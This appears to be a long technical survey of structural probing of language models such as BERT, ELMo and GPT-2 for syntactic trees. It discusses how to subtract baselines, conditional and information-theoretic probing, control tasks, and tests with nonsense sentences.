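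The best check would be to run the same code on an untrained RoBERTa and on the normal RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on the same text. The normal one is also a fairer comparison than BERT-base, which differs from RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1 in more than word order. If the untrained version also scored 9%, the procedure would almost certainly be at fault. Testing whether a linear regression can recover word position from the extracted vectors would help show whether the problem arose before or during probe training.

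Until someone rules out such faults, the 9.3% should not count as a finding about shuffled training, or as a baseline to subtract from BERT's score. The same caution applies to the conclusions that Vigneaux and colleagues base on it. They infer that fixed expressions such as *as well as* depend on word order, because these relations are among the easiest for BERT and among the hardest for the shuffled network. This is plausible, but the development section has only 51 such edges. At chance, a probe would get about five of them right, with a standard error of four percentage points, so a low rank among relations is weak evidence. They also argue that the effect of edge length on BERT's accuracy cannot be an artefact of the treebank or the scoring method, because it vanishes in the shuffled network, but a faulty probe would also make it vanish.

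## Ways to subtract a baseline

A gain depends on the baseline, the metric and the probe as well as on the trained network. When the gain is reported as a percentage, its size also depends on the quantity it is divided by.

### Gains on the 2019 scores

The table gives the gains of BERT-large's layer 15 over three of Hewitt and Manning's baselines.

| Baseline | UUAS gain (points) | DSpr gain | Root accuracy gain (points) |
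|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (static vectors) | 55.7 | 0.42 | 35.1 |
| Adjacency chain | 33.6 | 0.28 | 86.5 |
| Proj0 (untrained LSTM) | 22.7 | 0.13 | 25.0 |

Subtracting Proj0 gives a smaller gain on every metric than subtracting any other baseline. BERT-large's UUAS is 82.5, and its gain over Proj0 is 22.7 points, or 28% of that score. Proj0 misses 40.2% of the edges, and BERT-large misses 56% fewer.

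Both percentages are correct. The 28% is the share of the trained network's score that the baseline does not match, and the 56% is the share of the baseline's errors that the trained network removes. The share of errors removed is better for comparing gains over different baselines, because a baseline at 60% can be improved by at most 40 points. But it assumes that a perfect score is possible, which inconsistent annotation probably rules out. The chain scores 49% on the development section, so the 2026 scores of Vigneaux and colleagues mean that BERT-base removes 64% of its errors and ModernBERT removes 53%.

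On DSpr, the gain of 0.13 is 15% of the trained score, which makes the untrained network look stronger. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and only 19 edges, so a rough layout of the sentence is enough to rank many of the distances correctly. Part of the contrast with UUAS comes from the scale, because a rank correlation is not a proportion of correct answers. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Proj0's correlation of 0.73 becomes about 0.53, and BERT-large's becomes about 0.74. These figures are approximate because DSpr averages many correlations. On the squared scale, the gain is again 28% of the trained score.

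### Why baselines cannot be subtracted one after another

Subtracting both the chain's 48.9 and ELMo0's 26.8 from 82.5 would leave 6.8 points, but that figure is meaningless because it counts twice any edge that both baselines get right. In *the dog barked*, for example, the chain links *the* to *dog*, and a static probe may well do the same. Together, the two baselines could cover anywhere from 48.9% of the edges, if the chain includes every edge ELMo0 gets right, to 75.7%, if they have no correct edges in common.

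The gain credited to each source of information also depends on which is added first. Chance is about 10% on this treebank. Word order raises that to 48.9%, a gain of 39 points, and adding word identity through Proj0's random layer contributes another 11. If word identity comes first, ELMo0 gains 17 points over chance, and adding word order contributes another 33. Word identity therefore adds either 11 or 17 points, depending on the order, and neither figure is more correct.

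A sentence's words and their order together determine far more of its parse tree than either does alone. An annotator who has both can draw the whole tree, so a baseline that combined them perfectly would score close to 100%, and subtracting it would leave almost no gain for any network.

Proj0 combines them poorly, but a stronger probe can make up for much of this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a small neural probe on the same kind of untrained network, and the probe found the correct head for 86.5% of words.

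Choosing a single baseline for each question is safer. The strictest choice is the highest-scoring baseline that lacks the factor being tested.

| Question about the trained network | Strictest baseline |
|---|---|
| Do its trees reflect more than word positions? | Majority tree, or the chain where gold trees are scarce |
| Do its layers add anything to the words and positions in the input? | Layer 0, with position vectors |
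| Did training improve the layers that mix words? | Random layers over trained embeddings |
| Did training help at all, embeddings included? | The same architecture with all weights random |
| Does context help to label an edge whose two words are given? | Layer 0 vectors of both words |

A baseline with more information can still score lower. In Arabic, Chi and colleagues' random network scored below the chain baseline, which links adjacent words, so reporting only the random network would have overstated how much BERT captured beyond word order.

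A baseline must come from the same data as the scores it is subtracted from, so the 2019 baselines cannot be used for the 13 models in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Those models peaked at 0.65 to 0.76 DSpr and 56% to 67% UUAS on the English Web Treebank. In Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment, the word-order chain had a DSpr of 0.584 on ordinary sentences from that treebank, so the models' gain over word order is roughly 0.07 to 0.18.

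The same 2026 paper avoids subtraction in its main analysis by comparing sentence types with a single probe. According to the paper, the probe's overall accuracy then does not limit the direction or significance of an effect. This works as long as a baseline's results would not also differ between the sentence types. If the types differ in word order, for instance, a probe that uses only word positions could show a difference too.

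### Conditional probing

Ordinary subtraction can also penalise a network for losing information that the baseline has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline's vectors to both probes. If B is the baseline vector of a word, R its vector in the trained network and Perf a probe's performance, the two methods are:

- ordinary gain = Perf(R) − Perf(B)
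- conditional gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the vectors are joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space. Because both probes receive B, the comparison credits the trained vectors only for what they add to B.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 words have only one possible part of speech, and the other ten are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. A probe on static vectors gets 95 right, which is all 90 unambiguous words and half of the ambiguous ones. Suppose also that a network's vectors identify the part of speech of the ten ambiguous words but contain nothing about the other 90. If its probe guesses a fifth of those 90 correctly, it gets 28 right in total. The ordinary gain is −67 points, although the network's vectors resolve every case that needs context. A probe given both sets of vectors gets all 100 right, so the conditional gain is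 5 points.

Hewitt and colleagues measured performance in bits. A probe assigns a probability to every possible label, and its loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label. The uncertainty that remains for a given type of probe is the lowest average loss that any probe of that type can reach. A gain of one bit means the typical probability given to the correct label doubles.

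The classifiers were linear, and layer 0 was the baseline. One task was to label the relation between a word and its head from the word's vector alone. The ordinary gain was 0.99 bits for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.81 for its second. The conditional gains were 1.00 and 0.87. So the second layer had lost some of the information in the static vectors of layer 0, and ordinary subtraction understated what the layer added. Correcting for the loss narrowed the gap between the two layers from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

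The correction mattered more for parts of speech in RoBERTa. Ordinary gains fell in the later layers, but conditional gains held up much deeper into the network, so the later layers had mainly lost grammatical information that layer 0 already provided.

These experiments tested labels, not tree edges, but the method would extend easily to a structural probe. With B₁ and B₂ as the parts of its matrix that multiply the baseline and trained vectors, the predicted distance would be

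‖B₁(b_i − b_j) + B₂(h_i − h_j)‖²

Such a probe could learn to subtract one vector from the other, so it covers the method of Agarwal and colleagues, who subtracted layer-0 vectors before training. It could also recover any word order that a later layer had lost, if the baseline included positions. In BERT's middle layers, where probes already do best, the conditional gain would probably be close to the ordinary gain.

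### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether a gain says anything about the network. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the grammatical property and R the network's vectors,

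I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known.

Their argument has two steps. First, a network computes its vectors from the sentence, and computation cannot create information, so the vectors cannot contain more information about T than the sentence does. Second, if different sentences always produce different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors cannot contain less. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text.

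The proof also applies to an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors. Such a network preserves all the information, so with perfect probes the gain over random weights would be zero. The gain over single-word vectors could still be positive, but it would measure how much context matters in the language, whichever network produced the vectors.

Hewitt and colleagues respond with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to decode, and a network may be valuable because it has already done the decoding. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but in 2020 they considered ease of extraction too poorly defined to measure.

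They also estimated gains in practice, using the strongest neural probes they could train on multilingual BERT in 11 languages. The probes were given a word and its head and had to label the relation between them. For five languages, the table shows the gain over fastText in bits, as a share of the total uncertainty, and as a share of the uncertainty left with fastText.

| Language | Total | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain | Share of total | Share of remainder |
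|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 12.2% | 55% |
| Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 8.7% | 47% |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 4.1% | 29% |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 14% |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 4% |

Pimentel and colleagues emphasise that BERT adds at most 12% over a simple baseline, but in English the same gain removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. The Turkish gain is tiny by either measure. The task, labelling given edges, also favours the baseline, because static vectors are much better at this than at finding edges. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much BERT helps to recover whole trees.

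On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and most of the other estimates of the gain were negative. A true gain cannot be negative, because a word's contextual vector also identifies the word. The estimates can be negative because each imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty by the amount it falls short of a perfect probe, and the two probes' errors rarely cancel. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error in the gain is small when the two probes fit their data about equally well.

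A year later, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the theory to allow for limited data. It replaced the perfect probe with a learner that starts without knowledge of the task and updates its beliefs from a given number of examples. For such a learner, processing a sentence can add information, and an unhelpful representation can reduce it. With very few examples, BERT's large vectors led the learner to overfit, and it did worse than if it had ignored them. The framework thus defines ease of extraction as the information a learner can obtain from a set amount of data.

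### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from a network's vectors. A sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the bits needed to send it also count.

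There are two ways to include the probe's complexity in the message length. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. The online code doesn't send the weights. Instead, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data, both sides retrain, and the process repeats until all the labels have been sent. Vectors that let a probe learn from few examples shorten the message early on. The online code therefore combines in one number the comparisons that Zhang and Bowman made by cutting the training data to 10% and 1%.

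For labelling dependencies, ELMo's first contextual layer compares with its baselines as follows. The random network keeps ELMo's trained layer 0.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Random layers | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Variational code (thousands of bits) | 158 | 103 | 80 |
| Online code (thousands of bits) | 175 | 106 | 74 |

Voita and Titov argue that code length shows a difference between trained and random networks that accuracy hides. These figures support that only weakly. The trained network is 3.7 points more accurate, which means it makes 38% fewer errors than the random network, and its codes are 22% and 30% shorter. By all three measures, random layers provide about 70% of the improvement over layer 0. The stronger argument for code length is that it is less sensitive to the probe's design.

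*Pareto Probing* keeps accuracy and complexity separate because either can mislead by itself. Using only very simple probes can make a plain code for each word's identity look better than BERT, because the identity is easy to read off, while choosing probes only for accuracy turns the experiment into ordinary parser development. The paper trains 50 probes of different sizes on each set of vectors and measures each probe's complexity by how well it can memorise shuffled answers. A probe counts only if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve through these probes is called the hypervolume.

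On labelling tasks the curves were nearly flat, and looking up a word's usual label gave the right answer for 68% of English dependencies. The authors therefore recommended full parsing, where BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, a gain of 0.17 over fastText. The gain was 0.13 in Finnish, 0.10 in Basque and 0.04 in Turkish. In Marathi fastText led by 0.02, perhaps because the treebank has fewer than 3,000 training words. The fastText vectors had no position information, and the authors had removed the part of the parser that could have supplied it, so a baseline with both words and positions would probably have left smaller gains.

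### How the probe changes the gain

Two probes of the same size can give very different scores. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix and its formula for distance but changed what it was trained to do. The structural probe has to match the tree distance between every pair of words. Their version, a simple parser, minimises

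(total predicted length of the gold tree) − (total predicted length of the probe's own minimum spanning tree)

This is zero when the two trees are the same. The parser only needs to place linked words closer together than the alternatives, so it makes no difference whether two other words are four or six edges apart.

On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages and led by 11.1 points in English. The English lead is about half of BERT-large's 2019 gain over Proj0, and it came from changing only the training objective. The probe had the higher DSpr in every language, but most of that advantage disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues built a tree from each method's predictions and counted distances along it. The parser then led by 0.0006 on average.

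White and colleagues also kept the number of parameters fixed, but they made the distance non-linear:

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the scale. The result cannot exceed 2, so it changes quickly for close pairs and hardly at all for distant ones. UUAS rose by 4.8 points in English and by 8.4 in Tamil, while DSpr fell in three of the six languages, including English. More recently, Agarwal and colleagues trained a linear probe to pick each word's head. Its UAS was generally higher than the UUAS of their structural probe, even though UAS also requires the direction of each link to be right. The comparison is inexact because the head probe's task includes punctuation.

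A better probe may raise the baseline's score too, so these improvements do not show that the gain over the baseline is larger. Hewitt and Liang's results allow a direct check, because they ran two other probes on both ELMo1 and Proj0. Their bilinear probe scores each possible head by multiplying the word's vector, a matrix and the possible head's vector, and their neural probe has one hidden layer. Both probes choose a head for each word separately, so the chosen heads need not form a tree.

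| Probe | Proj0 (%) | ELMo1 (%) | Gain (points) | Share of Proj0's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (UUAS) | 59.8 | 77.0 | 17.2 | 43% |
| Bilinear (correct heads) | 79.9 | 89.7 | 9.8 | 49% |
| Neural (correct heads) | 86.5 | 92.5 | 6.0 | 44% |

The gain in points is almost two thirds smaller for the neural probe than for the structural probe, but the share of the baseline's errors removed is nearly the same. The scores come from different metrics and different sections of the treebank, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, the agreement is a good reason to report both measures.

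### Control tasks

Unlike a baseline, which tests the representation by changing the vectors, a control task tests the probe by keeping the vectors and changing the task. In Hewitt and Liang's control for dependency edges, every word in the vocabulary receives one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The rules have nothing to do with syntax, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real edges minus its accuracy on the control. On ELMo1 it was 6.7 points for the bilinear probe and −1.0 for the neural one, so the neural probe learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than English syntax. On Proj0 the neural probe's selectivity was −9.0, so memorised facts about individual words may account for much of its 86.5% accuracy on real edges.

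Selectivity cannot replace a baseline, because a highly selective probe may still get most of its edges from word order. Pimentel and colleagues also object that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language, so a probe should not lose credit for it. White and colleagues left selectivity out of their study because its control tasks work word by word, whereas a structural probe must reconstruct a whole tree.

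Description length can distinguish real tasks from control tasks when accuracy does not. With part-of-speech tags on ELMo's layer 0, Voita and Titov's probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the variational code for the random tags was 64% longer. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong answer for eight of them and code length for none.

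## Which tree edges the trained network adds

The adjacency chain contains every gold edge between neighbouring words and none between words further apart. No probe can find more of the neighbouring-word edges, so BERT-large's entire lead of 33.6 UUAS points must come from edges between words at least two positions apart. The two scores also give a minimum for how many of those longer edges the probe finds.

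### Neighbouring and longer edges

Let s be the share of gold edges that join neighbours. If a probe finds a share a of those edges and a share b of the longer ones, its score is

UUAS = s × a + (1 − s) × b

For the chain, a = 1 and b = 0, so s is simply the chain's UUAS. Since a cannot exceed 1 for any probe,

b ≥ (UUAS − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Hewitt and Manning measured 48.9 for the chain and 82.5 for BERT-large, so the probe on BERT-large finds at least 33.6 ÷ 51.1, or 66%, of the longer edges. Their untrained LSTM, Proj0, scored 59.8, so its probe finds at least 10.9 ÷ 51.1, or 21%. A 20-word sentence has about 9.7 longer edges, and on average the probe finds at least 6.4 of them with BERT-large and at least 2.1 with Proj0. The formula also gives the share of the chain's errors that a probe removes, because the chain's errors are exactly the longer edges.

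The true figures are higher if a probe misses some neighbouring edges. If BERT-large's probe found only 90% of them, it would have to find 75% of the longer edges to reach 82.5. If Proj0's probe found only 80%, it would have to find 40% of the longer ones. The 44-point difference between the two minimums is therefore exactly what training adds if both probes find the same share of neighbouring edges, but it is too large if BERT-large's probe finds more of them. Proj0's trees mostly stay close to the chain, which suggests that its probe finds most neighbouring edges and that 21% is not far below the true figure.

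The minimum is less informative for languages in which more edges join neighbours. Based on the multilingual BERT scores of Chi and colleagues, it is 71% for German but only 37% for Arabic, where the chain gets 57% of all edges. If the Arabic probe missed a tenth of the neighbouring edges, it would have to find 50% of the longer ones to reach the same score.

Hoover and colleagues measured the split directly, though for trees they built without a trained probe. They scored each pair of words by how much seeing one word raised the probability the model gave to the other, then took the highest-scoring tree with no crossing edges. With BERT-large, these trees contained 81% of the neighbouring edges but only 13% of the longer ones, barely more than the 10% in random trees of the same kind. The best transformer on longer edges, XLNet-base, reached 25%. Words that predict each other are thus a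 poor guide to longer edges, and the 66% depends on a probe trained on gold trees to read BERT's vectors.

The linear probe may still miss longer edges that the vectors encode. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) measured distances in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with its depth. UUAS for BERT-large's layer 16 rose from 81.7 to 85.9, which lifts the minimum for longer edges from 64% to 72%. The curved-space probe did particularly well on relations with a long average distance. It scored a point lower than the linear probe on ELMo0's static vectors, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it is more sensitive to syntax and not just a better parser. But they did not test it on Proj0, so the gain over an untrained network may not have grown.

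Many of these "longer" edges are still short. In *the old flight*, the edge from *the* to *flight* spans two positions, and a probe given only words and their positions could often find it. Edges between a verb and a distant subject are a harder test, but they make up a small part of any treebank.

### Distance, depth and misleading nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues studied these harder edges in BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B by training structural probes and polar probes, which also learn relation types, on the English Web Treebank. They sorted the test edges by linear distance, the depth of the head in the tree, and how unexpected the two words were in context. Accuracy fell as distance and depth increased but hardly changed with predictability. For heads at depth 10, trees from the trained probes were about as accurate as trees built from raw distances between the model's vectors.

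In ordinary text, distance and depth vary together with much else. The researchers therefore generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary, using four patterns:

- **Adverbs before the verb:** *The mouse quickly and silently moves*
- **Prepositional phrases after the subject:** *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves*
- **Clauses inside clauses:** *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*
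- **Clauses after clauses:** *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*

They scored only edges between a subject and its verb.

In the adverb sentences, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. This is a large drop, since each sentence has only one noun and one verb, and no other word could be the subject. It also suggests that the 66% for longer edges averages over cases that differ widely in difficulty, although that figure comes from newspaper text and the drop comes from artificial sentences.

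Depth lowers accuracy even when distance stays the same. In the clauses-inside-clauses pattern, the innermost subject always stands next to its verb (*fox protects*), yet the probes found this edge less often in sentences with more outer clauses. The chain finds it every time, so the trained network does worse than word order here, despite an overall gain of some 30 points. Within a single sentence, the innermost edge was still easier to find than the outer ones because its two words were closer together. In the clauses-after-clauses pattern, accuracy fell with depth and then partly recovered in the last clause.

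The probes can make mistakes when a noun other than the subject is next to the verb. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the subject is *mouse*, but *cat* is next to the verb. With just one phrase like *by the cat*, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than right ones, and it often linked the verb to both nouns. A tree with both links cannot also contain the gold edge between *mouse* and *cat*, because the three edges would form a loop. The probe also tended to miss the edge between the preposition and its noun. Results were somewhat better for BERT-large, which processes the words on both sides at once, than for the decoders.

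The polar probe's errors depended on grammar as well as position. It found the subject more often when the two nouns differed in number, as in *The mouse by the cats moves*, where only *mouse* agrees with the verb. Changing *cats* to *cat* leaves the word order the same, so the chain and the majority tree would be the same for both sentences. But a probe on static vectors and positions might show the same effect, since *cat* and *cats* have different static vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared their probes with word order and raw activations, but not with a word-and-position baseline or an untrained network.

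They offer three explanations for the failures. Most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The models may encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, and the results of Chen and colleagues support this explanation. Or the models may not encode the whole tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training a probe on sentences with many long edges to help test the first explanation.

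### Easy and hard relations

UUAS also averages over types of relation. For each of their five models, Vigneaux and colleagues measured the share of edges in each of 42 relations that a structural probe recovered without being given the relation labels.

The probe on BERT-base did best on relations with a small set of words and a fixed pattern:

- the parts of fixed expressions such as *as well as*
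- passive auxiliaries (*was*–*delayed* in *The flight was delayed*)
- *there* as a dummy subject (*there*–*is* in *There is a flight*)

Copulas and adjectives came a little lower. Relative clauses and coordinated words (*cats*–*dogs* in *cats and dogs*) were harder still. Two relations that join clauses were near the bottom: adverbial clauses (*left*–*rained* in *She left because it rained*) and parataxis (*left*–*said* in *The flight, she said, left early*). Objects and other complements of verbs ranked higher than subjects.

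Frequency does not explain the ranking. Adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries are at opposite ends of it, but the development section has similar numbers of each (293 and 286). The hardest relations have little effect on the total score. Adverbial clauses and parataxis together make up 1% of the edges, so a network that missed all of them would lose about one point of UUAS. Six relations (prepositions, their objects, determiners, noun compounds, subjects and adjectives) account for 57% of the edges.

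Vigneaux and colleagues found that distance and the variety of a relation's heads predict most of the differences between relations. Their measure of variety is an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have word x as head, and Z is the similarity of two words' fastText vectors, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with similarity 0, H is 1 bit. H falls to 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5, and to 0 if their vectors are the same.

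For BERT-base, the fitted equation for the share of edges recovered is

1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 M + 0.163 S

M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the relation's linear distances. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations (R² = 0.736). The coefficient of S is positive because, at the same mean, a relation with more varied distances usually has more short edges too. The variety of the dependents made no significant difference.

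The second column of the table below uses the formula for longer edges and a chain score of 49%. The last two columns show how many points a relation loses if all its distances double, or if its heads become one bit more varied, taking M as a natural logarithm.

| Model | Peak UUAS (%) | Longer edges found, minimum (%) | R² | Distances doubled | Heads one bit more varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
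| BERT-base | 81.5 | 64 | 0.736 | −17 | −8.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 78.8 | 58 | 0.609 | −16 | −6.7 |
| GPT-J | 78.3 | 57 | 0.746 | −13 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 | 56 | 0.744 | −15 | −7.6 |
| ModernBERT | 76.2 | 53 | 0.700 | −15 | −5.6 |

The effects are similar in all five models, which differ in size and design. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction, because if a network had a fully abstract notion of "subject", subjects would be no harder to recover when their verbs are more diverse.

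*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022), the paper that introduced DepProbe, suggests that this may be partly due to the probe. It compared the linear probe with a full parser in 13 languages. The probe had more trouble with relations open to a larger set of words, which often had longer edges too. The parser, which could also adjust the network's weights, handled more of the difficult cases.

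The regression also has no baseline, so it describes a probe's score rather than what the trained network adds. The chain's score for a relation is the share of that relation's edges that join neighbouring words, so it must fall as distances grow. The same regression on the chain would therefore probably show a strong effect of distance too. A probe on static vectors has to learn how each word behaves, so varied heads might also lower its score. Vigneaux and colleagues did repeat the regression on the network trained on shuffled text, but that network's chance-level scores probably reflect a fault in the experiment.

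The relations that probes recover best are not the ones where a trained network adds most over the chain. For fixed expressions, possessive *'s* and verb particles (*up* in *give up*), at least 90% of each relation's edges join neighbouring words, so even a perfect probe could beat the chain by at most ten points. The chain finds few adverbial clauses, because a conjunction and a subject usually separate the two verbs, so even a low probe score there is mostly improvement over the chain.

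Clausal complements give the clearest sign that BERT-base does more than favour short links. In *I think he needs cookies*, the edge joins *think* and *needs*. These edges cover the widest range of distances in the treebank, yet BERT-base's accuracy on them stays almost flat as distance grows. For negation, copulas and auxiliaries, its accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of distance. Averaged over all relations, accuracy drops steeply at first and then levels off after a few words, whereas the chain's accuracy is zero at distances of two or more.

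### Sentences without sensible meaning

A probe might find some longer edges from the meanings of the words. In *The chef who visited the stores cooks*, it could link *chef* to *cooks* because chefs cook and stores do not. To remove this cue, two groups replaced the content words of treebank sentences and kept the original trees. Both trained their probes on ordinary sentences and used the altered ones only for testing.

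Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. *The dog chases the cats* could become *The plim glorks the vusks*. They added regular English endings to one-syllable pseudowords from a list that an earlier study had checked for plausibility, which gave 1,361 different words. Each pseudoword replaced a word with the same detailed part of speech, such as plural noun. They left function words unchanged.

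They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes. One was the perceptron probe, their name for the simple parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with the structural probe. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the altered sentences. BERT still led the baseline of fastText and position vectors by 20.4 points on these sentences, a smaller lead than on ordinary text.

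With the structural probe, BERT's DSpr lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017, or by 77%. GPT-2's DSpr fell to 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584. The majority tree and the chain don't depend on the words, so they score the same on both versions of a sentence, and any drop in a network's score reduces its lead by the same amount. The percentages are large partly because the leads were small to begin with; BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041.

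Arps and colleagues replaced words with other real words, so *The dog chases the cats* could become *The meeting paints the rivers*. A substitute had to occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, only another verb that takes an object could replace a verb with an object. Other rules covered details such as *a* versus *an*. Two annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method that did not match these relations.

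On these sentences, the English UAS of multilingual BERT fell by only 3.8 points, from 74.2 to 70.4. The baselines in this experiment, which use the words as well, unlike the chain, also lost points. The table compares the trained network with its layer 0. The arrows go from results on ordinary sentences to results on altered ones.

| UAS (%) | Trained network | Layer 0 | Gain over layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
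| Arabic | 63.1 → 55.8 | 43.3 → 37.5 | 19.8 → 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 → 70.4 | 45.6 → 42.1 | 28.6 → 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 → 71.6 | 48.2 → 45.2 | 27.8 → 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 → 81.0 | 49.7 → 44.2 | 34.7 → 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 → 72.2 | 46.6 → 43.3 | 28.8 → 28.9 |

The gain hardly changes in English or Russian and grows in German. The English gain over a fully random network falls only from 36.4 points to 35.5. So most of what multilingual BERT adds to its input does not depend on sensible combinations of words. However, some of the original meaning survives, since the method found substitutes for only 59% of English verbs.

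A real word substituted into a sentence loses its connection in meaning to the other words but keeps its usual grammar. *Paints*, for example, is still a verb that usually takes an object, and the network has seen it many times. The network has never seen a pseudoword, so it must infer the word's role from its ending, its position and the function words around it. Pseudowords are therefore the stricter test of whether a network can build a tree without knowing the words.

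Arps and colleagues also tried substitutes that matched only the part of speech. A verb that takes no object could then replace one that has an object, so a word's usual dependents could differ from those in the tree. English UAS fell by 8.2 points to 66.0, compared with a loss of 3.8 points for the more closely matched substitutes. In German, the looser matching lowered UAS by only 1.3 points more. English probes thus seem to rely considerably on what kinds of dependents a word usually takes, which is knowledge about grammar as much as about meaning.

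Some of the 15.4-point drop may have nothing to do with either. Where a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of the first piece. For many pseudowords, that piece would not include the ending that marks a plural or a verb form, although attention could still carry some of this information into its vector. Arps and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the pieces. The probes were also not trained on any pseudoword vectors. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that their drops may reflect a weakness of the probes. They say a fair test of the models would also train the probes on sentences with pseudowords, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

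Some results suggest that nonsense lowers scores more for decoders, which might be expected because they compute each word's vector without seeing the words after it. GPT-2 was the only model to fall below the chain on pseudowords. With real substitutes, the multilingual decoder mGPT lost more UAS than multilingual BERT in all five languages (12.6 points against 7.3 in Arabic, and 5.5 against 3.8 in English). But in the English-only comparison by Arps and colleagues, GPT-2 and RoBERTa each lost 3.6 points, though this was a larger share of GPT-2's score, which started at 53.1 against RoBERTa's 70.9.

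## Whether the remaining gain shows learned syntax

Training raises the UUAS of ELMo and multilingual BERT by 17 to 28 points over the same architecture with random weights. Three steps lead from this gain to the conclusion that a network learned syntax and relies on it:

1. Training changed the vectors in a way that helps the probe.
2. The change consists of information about how the words of a sentence fit together, and not just better raw material from which a probe can learn to parse.
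3. The network uses this information when it predicts words.

Hewitt and Manning argued for the first two. Their untrained network, Proj0, had the same architecture as ELMo's first layer and was tested with the same kind of probe, so only the trained weights can account for ELMo's lead. Because a linear map seems too simple to parse by itself, they took the result as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Manning, Hewitt and three co-authors made the same case in 2020 in *Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision*. Recent work often starts from this conclusion. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* cites both papers as having established that language models encode syntactic structure.

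The first step is hard to dispute, because Chi and colleagues found a similar gain even when the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The other two are more controversial.

### A copy of the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, proposed another explanation for high probe scores, which they called the context-only hypothesis. A word's trained vector might contain a compressed copy of the surrounding words, and the probe might learn to parse from that copy.

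To test whether such copies exist, they trained a small neural classifier to predict, from one word's vector, the word a fixed number of positions away. The classifier chose among 8,282 words and was trained on about 43,000 examples from the English Web Treebank. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best BERT-base layer for each column.

| Vectors | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two away | Three away |
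|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| BERT-base | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |

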